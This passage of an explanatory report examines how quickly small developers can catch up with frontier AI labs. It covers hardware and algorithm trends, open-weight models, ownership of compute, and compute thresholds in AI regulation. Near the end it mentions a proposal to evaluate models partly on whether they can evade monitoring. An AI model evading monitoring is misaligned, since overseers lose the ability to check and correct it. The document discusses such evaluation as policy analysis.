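|---|---|---|
| Hardware doubles every 2.2 years, algorithms don't improve | 22 years | 44 years |
| Hardware doubles every 2.2 years, algorithms improve 6-fold a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
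| Hardware doubles every 5 years, algorithms improve 6-fold a year | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Hardware doesn't improve, algorithms improve 6-fold a year | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| Hardware doesn't improve, algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |

When the small firm matches the original model after 3.3 years, the developer with $1 billion can train a model equivalent to one trained with 1,000 times the original's computation. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that difference is about 1.2 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If both budgets stay constant, the small firm remains that far behind indefinitely, though its models keep improving.

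Training budgets have grown, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4. On a fixed budget, better algorithms and cheaper chips together would add about 0.35 points a year, while the frontier has been gaining 0.55. Anyone who can't spend more has therefore been falling further behind by about 0.2 points a year.

The gap between richer and poorer developers closes on tasks where performance can only improve up to a limit. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by training a better one. But in direct contests such as securities trading, Pilz and colleagues expect even a slight lead to be valuable.

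The example also assumes that small actors learn about new algorithms as soon as large ones do. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, which now spread mainly through leaks, staff changing jobs and independent rediscovery. The waits in the table are therefore probably too short for a small actor training its own model.

### If hardware gains slow

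In the table, a complete halt in hardware progress adds only about seven months to the small firm's wait. That estimate is too low if progress in algorithms depends on hardware, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that need computing power.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

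**(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45**

If price-performance doubled every 2.2 years, a fixed research budget would buy 23 times as much computing after ten years. With labor unchanged, progress would then be about four times as fast (23^0.45 ≈ 4.1) as if prices had stayed level. The exponents are only one researcher's choice, and the formula leaves out the possibility that ideas get harder to find. The formula still suggests that a long stall in hardware would slow algorithms as well, unless developers spent more on chips or AI took over much of the research labor.

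Slower hardware progress matters less for matching human abilities than for simulating a brain. A simulation that needs 10^22 operations per second can get cheaper mainly through better hardware, unless researchers discover that they can leave out some of the biology.

### Downloadable models

Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. They then drop this assumption because a developer can publish a model's parameters, and anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training. Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023, and the practice has become widespread. Of the 135 price records for the GPQA benchmark that Gundlach and colleagues analyzed, 72 were for downloadable models.

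Downloadable models trail the best private ones by a few months to a year, according to earlier research cited by Gundlach and colleagues. In November 2025, downloadable models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices, while private models mostly held the highest scores. For a small actor, a lag of a year or less is far better than the 3.3 years in the training example, but it depends on a large developer paying for the training and then giving the model away, whether out of generosity or as a business strategy.

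Whether a model runs on a consumer graphics card depends mainly on memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. One with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a server. A person with $1,000 who wants the larger model's abilities has to rent time on someone else's machine or wait until developers fit those abilities into a smaller model. A low price per answer doesn't mean that a model fits on a home computer, because a provider can spread the cost of a large server over many customers.

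Publishing the parameters also ends the developer's control over the model. A company that sells access can refuse customers and change its safeguards, but once it publishes the parameters, it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

### Who owns the computing power

Five large US cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate reported by ITPro, but they rent much of it out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world total, though their share could grow much larger within a few years.

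The rest makes renting possible for small actors, but they operate at a much smaller scale than the largest AI companies. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. A small firm that spent $800,000 on two H100 servers would have 16. If both used the same downloaded model, OpenAI could run tens of thousands of times as many copies, or let each one reason for much longer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the best results keep requiring more computation per answer, access to them may become concentrated among users with large budgets.

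Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use this advantage for protection, by finding and fixing security flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. The researchers are less hopeful about biology, where a better model may not be able to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

### Rules that start at a computing threshold

Some laws and proposals apply only to models whose training takes more than a set number of operations. Barnett (2025) describes thresholds above which developers would have to report their training runs, accept monitoring or, in some proposals, stop. Such a rule is easy to state before training begins, and it spares small developers. At current hardware rental prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs about 250 times as much as the largest small-actor budget.

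A fixed computing threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls 6-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. At 3-fold a year, the same drop would take about two years. If hardware also improves, then in roughly two and a half to four years a small firm that knew the algorithms could train a model with that ability for $1 million.

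Frontier models can already fall below regulatory compute thresholds. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called the threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point, and most of its own 2026 models used less. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

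David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and so favor the best-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the threshold at about a hundredth of the computation that leading models use. A run of that size costs $25 million at current rental prices, so the rule would affect medium-sized companies but no one with $1 million or less. If price-performance doubles every 2.2 years, $1 million would cover such a run in about ten years.

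Lowering the threshold far enough to cover every dangerous model would be impractical, because it would also cover a vast number of harmless programs. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations, a millionth of 10^26, and that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. Renting that much computation now costs about $250.

Training thresholds also don't apply to people who only run a model. A computer that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^22 in a year, far below any of these thresholds, and running a downloaded model involves no training. A rule of this kind can affect such users only through the original developer, by requiring tests before the parameters are published.

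Anthropic proposes judging models by what they can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to developing new AI, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. This approach would identify a capable model regardless of the resources used to train it. It is feasible for a handful of large developers, but there would not be enough evaluators for every firm that can spend $1 million on training.
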